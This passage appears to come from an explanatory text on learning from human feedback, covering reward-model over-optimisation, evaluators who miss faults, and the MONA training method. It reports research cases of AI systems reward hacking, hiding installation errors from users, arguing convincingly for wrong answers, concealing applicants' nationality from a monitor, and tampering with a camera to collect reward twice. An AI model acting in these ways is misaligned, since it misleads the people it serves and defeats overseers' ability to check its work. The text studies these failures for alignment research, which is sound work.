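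The agent kept a probability for each square, starting at 0.5. One good label raised it to 0.75, and one bad label lowered it to 0.25. The agent then took the route with the highest predicted reward and received another comment.

Twenty-six people took part, and each run had four rounds of feedback. People who were told how to phrase their comments taught the agent better than people who chose between two routes or commented only on the route as a whole. In the early rounds, they also taught it better than a program that correctly reported whether each visited square was on the path, because their comments could mention squares the agent had not visited yet.

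In this method, people still judge the system's behaviour during training, as they do with approval and comparisons. But "go above the clock" is an instruction rather than an evaluation, and the person has to know the right answer to give it. The evaluators could see the path and describe it square by square. Someone who wants a more graceful movement or a kinder reply may not be able to say what should change, and the experiment did not test such requirements.

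## Over-optimising a learned score

Over-optimisation means training so hard on a learned score that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This can happen even when the reward model predicts evaluators' choices as well as another evaluator would. Developers usually check the reward model's accuracy on answers from the existing policy. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that the reward model overrates, even if they were too rare to affect the accuracy check.

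### Picking the top score

The simplest way to optimise a learned score is best-of-$n$ selection, which doesn't change the language model. The model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality $X$ of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error $Z$ with the same distribution. This reward model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other. The expected quality of an answer with score $c$ is

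$$E[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)} = \frac{c}{2}$$

On average, half of any high score is therefore error. Adding candidates increases the error in the winning score, but it also improves the winner's quality.

A single systematic flaw can change this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a long apology with a true quality of −1, and the reward model scores it 8.

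| Candidates | Top score, random errors only | True quality | Top score, with overrated apologies | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

With 10 candidates, there is a 1% chance that at least one is an apology. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 candidates and almost 100% with 10,000. An accuracy test would hardly reveal the flaw, because only about one random pair in 500 contains an apology.

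### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

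The gold score rose and then fell. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Averaged over many prompts, the results followed simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score was

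$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to that point, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000 candidates.

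They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because they slow improvement without reversing it, as in the left half of the table above.

Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
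|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Take reinforcement learning with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The peak is at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$.

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 | −1.25 |

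A policy trained to a KL divergence of 148 is no better than when it started, and training it further makes it worse. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 raises the peak gain to 2.24 and moves it to a KL divergence of 41.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, but going over the same ones four times made none. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

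Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

The synthetic set-up measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. It leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want, including errors in the human judgements. The riddle shows one such difference. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that this comparison can't detect. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may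 not hold for systems that can.

### Agents that exploited a fixed reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had already reported over-optimisation in agents that played nine Atari games. The agents first imitated an expert's play, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons, supplying up to 6,800 while the agent trained.

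The researchers then took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than those trained while the reward model was still changing, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed.

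The reward models generally matched the game's score closely across spans of 1,000 steps but less closely across spans of 25, and in some games an agent could exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

With continuing feedback, agents sometimes got worse for a while as their predicted reward rose, but the researchers found no lasting exploitation. An evaluator who keeps watching can correct a loophole once it shows up in the clips. Nobody could correct the endless *Pong* rallies this way, because the reward model was frozen. The frozen models had learned from the full 6,800 labels, so a shortage of labels does not explain their failure. Those labels covered the behaviour of an earlier agent, which had not found the same loopholes.

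At the researchers' estimate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours. The comparisons must be spread over the whole training run, though, so someone has to be available throughout. Fresh feedback also can't correct a goal that the evaluators convey wrongly. When people judged *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

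### Fresh feedback for language models

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of fresh feedback. Splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the gain. In the worked case, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the peak gain of 1.79. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that each round starts from the previous round's policy.

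*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, again with a large reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive score even at high divergences. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

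The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the original model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' assumption that each round builds on the last may therefore hold only if training stops early in every round.

Fresh feedback is the best-supported remedy, but it takes a lot of labour and compute. People have to judge new answers in every round, training the reward model takes more compute as the data grows, and restarting discards the previous round's policy training.

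### How far the data can support training

More comparisons allow more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. Ignoring constants, the gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

The formula suggests raising the limit on KL divergence in proportion to $\log M$. A smaller limit leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the policy can move twice as far in KL divergence, but the achievable gain rises by only about 41%.

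Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, and the trend persisted when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. Their experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

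### KL penalties

A KL penalty is standard and takes little compute. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies collapsed even with a KL penalty, though the penalty was very small.

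Whether a penalty can work depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a penalty can allow real improvement if very large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution). If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

Suppose the original model gives some answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer once in 1,000 attempts gains 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. The other 999 answers are as good as before, so users would notice almost no change despite the enormous gain in reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward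 may not.

### Several reward models

Developers can also score each answer with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. If $k$ models have independent errors as large as in the first example, averaging divides the variance of the error by $k$. The share of a high score that reflects true quality then rises from a half to $k/(k+1)$, or 80% with four models. But if all four overrate apologies, averaging does not reduce that error.

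Experiments suggest that reward models share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human comparisons and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Several of the exploits it examined worked on the whole ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgements of several others. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

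Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the best method by the fourth round. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to score every answer during training, so it is most useful when its members are capable and make different mistakes.

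### Larger reward models and reasoning judges

Making the reward model larger helped in both sets of synthetic experiments. It lowered $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' work and raised the gold score for every strategy compared in Wolf and colleagues' work. A larger model also takes more compute to run, since it has to score every training answer.

A newer option is a judge that reasons before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared language-model judges with and without reasoning. Policies trained with ordinary judges showed the familiar pattern of rising training reward and falling gold score. Those trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores on both training and new prompts. This is promising, but the gold judge was itself a language model, so a high score could reflect better answers or a weakness that both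 judges share, and only human evaluators could tell the difference.

### Removing a known bias

When developers know what a reward model overrates, they can try to correct for it, and they usually target length. In the 2024 study of DPO and similar methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain how such corrections can fail. If a reward model can no longer favour long answers, training may instead push the policy towards a trait that often accompanies length, such as a confident style. They prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can give identical results whether a correction has worked or merely shifted the problem, even when the tester knows the true reward. Developers therefore need to measure several biases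 at once in the newly trained policy's answers. None of the 30 published studies Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to certify that its correction had worked.

### Early stopping

Stopping at the peak avoids the decline, but developers cannot locate the peak from the learned score. A fixed limit on KL divergence can help if they have measured the peak in a similar run. The two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at almost the same divergence, so a trial with a small policy may show roughly where a larger one will peak. The same limit does not suit both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

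A small divergence does not prove that training is safe either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training software often records this figure per token, and if it did so here, the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. By the end of training, the model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set of questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

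Such a decline is easy to detect on legal questions with known answers. When the goal is a helpful tone or a good summary, developers have to ask people to compare answers from successive versions of the policy. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a real drop of 5 points is only just detectable. Checking ten versions this way takes 4,000 comparisons. If each takes an hour, as comparisons of professional work did in *GDPval*, one person would need about two years of full-time work.

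## Faults the evaluator cannot see

Even a reward model that predicted evaluators' judgements perfectly would learn their mistakes. If people approve wrong answers because they can't see the errors, the reward model learns to score those answers highly, and the policy learns to produce more of them. Fresh feedback doesn't help if the new judgements contain the same mistake, as when evaluators approved the gripper that only seemed to hold an object.

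Evaluators miss faults when they cannot see the evidence or lack the time or skill to use it.

### What the evaluator believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of an agent's work. For example, a user may rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it read.

In their model, the agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, which has a true return $G(\vec{s})$. The evaluator sees only some observations of it, $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, such as a log file. She forms a belief $B$ about which sequences could have produced those observations, and judges the agent by their average return:

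$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B\bigl(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s})\bigr)\, G(\vec{s}')$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns the apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true return, $G$. It therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest average true return, $J$.

The evaluator can err in either direction:

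$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much she overestimates a sequence, and $E^-$ is how much she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$, to define two failures, each relative to the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
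- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$. The evaluator underestimates it less, but it achieves less.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead describes the work in detail for the whole hour. The advisor learns more about the work, but the two of them have no time left to decide what to do next.

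Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that apparent value equals true value plus the evaluator's net error:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the favoured policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. The same applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices.

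Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. A policy can become deceptive in this sense just because training reinforces whatever earns approval.

### A failed installation

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also hide any error message from the installation. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

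After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. Suppose the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $1 - 6 = -5$, so she values this log at −2. An open failure is worth −4. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Value to the evaluator |
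|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF favours hiding errors, even though showing them is actually better. This is called deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points. Half the attempts fail, so she overestimates the policy by 1.5 points on average.

A more suspicious evaluator could prevent this. If she thinks the log conceals a failure with probability $q$, she values it at $1 - 6q$. Hiding a failure stops being advantageous when this value falls below −4, so she has to be more than 83% sure that something went wrong.

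But suspicion can also cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time. Trying openly is now worth −2.5, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a log without a CUDA message conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. RLHF then favours an open attempt, which avoids suspicion but will probably fail and leaves the user 3.5 points worse off than stopping would.

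### Which assumptions matter

The deceptive result occurs only if the evaluator doesn't know how the assistant usually behaves. If she knew that the assistant always hid its failures, she would read a log without a CUDA message as a failure and value it at −5. Hiding would then be worth 3.0 to her, less than the open attempt. Lang and colleagues note that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic. Developers can still tell evaluators about bad habits they have already found.

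The model also assumes that the evaluator calculates expected returns and chooses between items by the Bradley–Terry formula. Real people do not reason this neatly, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximises the learned return. It identifies the behaviour that training rewards, but a particular training run may never produce that behaviour. For example, an assistant that never tries hiding an error can't learn that hiding errors increases its reward.

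If developers knew what evaluators believed, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed, and the method found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so developers can infer only an average value for the two cases from the evaluator's choices. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous there too. With real people, developers would also have to estimate beliefs that differ from one evaluator to another.

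Finally, the model assumes that the evaluator's observations depend only on what happened, not on what the agent tells her. This leaves out much of what language models do, since they can also argue for their wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments as well as the models' answers.

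The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge the models' output from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. For the passages, 35 evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had 3 minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from general preferences from users of the Chatbot Arena website. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied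 on a few simple tests.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

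The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

With the specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If the answers were correct as often as before, the changes in approval and error rate imply that evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per 100 questions, so they had not simply become more generous.

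The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so less effort does not explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, which means the effect did not come from a few gullible people.

The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

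After RLHF, the question-answering models defended wrong answers more consistently, sometimes with invented evidence. The programming model's incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests evaluators wrote.

### How far the results reach

One objection to the programming result is that the researchers built the weakness into the reward, since a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues reply that this reward resembled human judgement. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the verdicts and true correctness. The objection does not apply to the question-answering results, because both of those reward models had learned from people.

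More time would probably have reduced the errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes evaluators could only search for relevant parts. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

But the specific reward model had also been trained on data from people who had no time limit, and training with it still made the evaluators worse at judging. Errors in the reward model may explain some of this. The study therefore does not separate faulty human judgement from over-optimisation of a learned score, though it does show that the resulting mistakes fooled real people as well as getting past the reward model.

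The models had only about 7 billion parameters. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but evaluators might find the remaining ones harder to catch.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This kind of probe had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. A detector that works on planted faults may therefore miss faults that arise from ordinary training.

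### Giving evaluators more to go on

The simplest remedy for missing evidence is to show it to the evaluator. If the installation log recorded every error and couldn't be altered by the assistant, the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. But a complete log can run to thousands of lines, and an evaluator who reads only the last few learns little.

Developers could instead combine many quick judgements with a smaller number of thorough ones, which Lang and colleagues mention as a possible compromise. In the installation example, suppose an inspector discovers a fraction $f$ of the hidden failures and values them at −5, while the rest still appear to be worth −2. A hidden failure then appears to be worth $-2 - 3f$ on average, which is worse than an open failure only if $f$ is above two-thirds. Occasional inspections would therefore not be enough by themselves. They would work better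 if they also made evaluators more suspicious of logs without a CUDA message, or if developers added a large penalty for each failure they caught.

When the evidence is available but takes too long to check, another AI system can help by writing a critique of the answer, generating test cases, dividing the task into smaller parts, or debating the answer with a second system. A critique that points to one line of a program lets the evaluator check that line instead of searching the whole program. A critique helps less when evidence is missing, unless the critic has access to evidence that the evaluator lacks.

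A critic can also report faults that don't exist. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are wrong, and the critic reports a fault in 80% of the wrong programs and 20% of the right ones. It will report 8 real faults and 18 false ones. An evaluator who trusts every critique will reject more good programs than bad ones, so she still needs the skill to check the critic's claims. If developers also trained the critic on her approval, it could learn to sound convincing, just as the model it criticises could.

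Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches ordinary bugs may not catch the ones left after a model has trained against human judgement.

Evaluators could also wait to see what happens before judging. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing them a simulated outcome of the AI system's action first. Someone who asks for advice might approve a confident answer immediately, but not after seeing that it leads to the wrong result. This makes it harder for a single answer to win approval by sounding good. But an agent rewarded based on outcomes can also increase its reward by changing how those outcomes look to the evaluator.

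### Approving actions instead of outcomes

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano, the backflip study's lead author, had proposed an agent that chooses the action its operator would rate most highly. Designers usually give a capable agent a goal instead and let it find actions that achieve the goal. If the goal is slightly wrong, the agent may pursue it in ways nobody wanted.

*Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's later essay on the idea, describes an agent that picks the action its operator would consider best on reflection. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the operator would endorse each step. It has no reason to take a step she would object to, however well the plan would turn out.

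The condition "on reflection" matters because it refers to what the operator would think after considering the matter properly, rather than what she would click after three minutes. Nobody can observe that considered judgement directly, so a training method has to rely on the judgements people actually give.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The learner chooses the action with the highest immediate score:

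$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The learner is as short-sighted as the early TAMER agents, so any foresight must come from the overseer, who has to estimate $r^A$ without seeing what the action led to.

The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, for example, a language model first writes tests from a description of a programming problem, then writes a program and earns points for each test the program passes. The overseer scores the tests on correctness but not on how thoroughly they cover the problem.

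Suppose the overseer gives thorough tests and trivial tests the same score, 1. A program written for the thorough tests then scores 0.6 on average, while one written for the trivial tests scores 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 1.6 and 2, so it favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the scores for the tests, which are equal, so it doesn't favour trivial ones. It doesn't reward thoroughness either, because the overseer left that out of her score.

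Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, an agent has no incentive to choose an action for its effect on later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for its current action, for instance by making a bad action sound sensible. MONA therefore can't stop a model from defending a wrong answer convincingly, as Wen and colleagues' models did, or from flattering a user.

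### Three experiments

In the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward during training than MONA, but produced programs that did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs for each method. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They acknowledge that this may have affected how it learned.

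The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first had to rewrite an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

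Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning passed on the applicant's nationality without alerting the monitor, and scored higher than they could have without it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these models performed much worse. The change did not affect MONA's models, which reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

The monitor had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still concealed the information. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to conceal information, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment.

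The third experiment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that interfered with the camera could push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference using the published code.

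In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval, which they calculated from a policy that behaved as intended. When they added errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without tampering at some planning horizons. But a real developer would have to find a suitable horizon without having a policy that already behaved as intended.

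### When approval depends on results

An overseer could try to make better estimates by having a fixed copy of the model complete the task after each action, then scoring the result. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, the model learned to influence the copy's decision through the rewritten text, so nationality again affected who got a loan.

They describe several ways to form approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

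| How the overseer decides what to approve | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would complete the task herself after this action | The agent is limited to plans she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent gets no credit for good actions she doesn't understand |
| She asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | They may predict success without saying that it depends on a trick |
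| She completes the task herself in a simulation and scores the result | The agent can steer her into completing a trick without noticing |
| The agent completes the task in a simulation and she scores the result | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| The agent completes the task for real and she scores the result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one. They disagree with the approach of *RLHS* for future systems more capable than people, where they think it is safer to judge actions by foresight and find other ways to prevent tricks within a single step. The two proposals address different failures. Seeing an outcome can expose a bad answer that sounded good, while judging without seeing it removes the reward for manipulating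 the outcome.

### What foresight gives up

MONA discourages good strategies that the overseer does not understand, along with bad ones. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move initially looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

MONA is more useful in tasks where success is hard to measure and the agent can affect the measurement, neither of which is true of Go. Agents trained with it can still exceed human performance in some tasks, because the overseer only has to recognise good actions.

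Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems more capable than those of early 2025, and for special cases where developers could not tolerate even a few concealed failures. They did not recommend it for most uses of the early 2025 systems, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' tricks.

### Removing the incentive or moving the burden

The trainer of a short-sighted learner has to know which steps are good, and critics object that this is the hardest part of the task. The owner of a robot that prunes fruit trees, for example, would have to know in winter which cuts will lead to a good harvest, instead of waiting until autumn to count the apples. If she knows less about pruning than the robot could learn from experience, her knowledge limits how well it can learn to prune.

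Critics also have a formal argument that approval and reward are less different than they seem. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, there is a reward function that leads to the same choices in ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

With this reward, the optimal action values satisfy $Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. $Q = M$ solves this equation, so a far-sighted learner with reward $R$ prefers the same actions as a short-sighted learner with approval $M$. Short-sightedness alone therefore doesn't make an agent safe. If the overseer approves every step of a harmful plan because she expects a good result, the agent will learn the plan.

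Defenders can accept the equation and still prefer approval, because the evaluator's errors affect ordinary and short-sighted learners differently. Suppose she mistakenly gives 10 extra points whenever the robot reaches a certain state. To an ordinary learner with $\gamma = 0.9$, that mistake is worth about 5.9 points from five steps away, so the learner may go out of its way to reach the state. A short-sighted learner ignores the mistake until the state is one action away. The equation also assumes that the agent can't influence its own feedback, but the camera agent did influence its feedback.

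But this defence works only if the evaluator does not make the same mistake when she looks ahead. If she expects the overrated state to be good, she will approve the steps that lead there. For example, an orchard owner who believes that heavy pruning always improves the harvest will approve too many cuts in winter. Counting the apples might have corrected her. Foresight gives better protection when the evaluator would be fooled only by seeing a manipulated result, such as the view from a blocked camera.

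The two sides also disagree about how much help the evaluator can get. AI systems could help her predict consequences or debate them in front of her. Defenders hope an evaluator with such help could stay ahead of the agent she trains. Critics reply that if her forecasts are good enough to train a highly capable agent, they may contain enough of the agent's future behaviour to mislead her as well. Farquhar and colleagues' prediction market has this weakness, because forecasters can correctly predict a high score that depends on a trick.

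Short-sighted training such as MONA does not guarantee a short-sighted model. An agent may need to plan far ahead to work out what a far-sighted overseer will approve, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue a trick for reasons unrelated to its reward. MONA removes one incentive for such tricks, but developers would still have to check what the model does.

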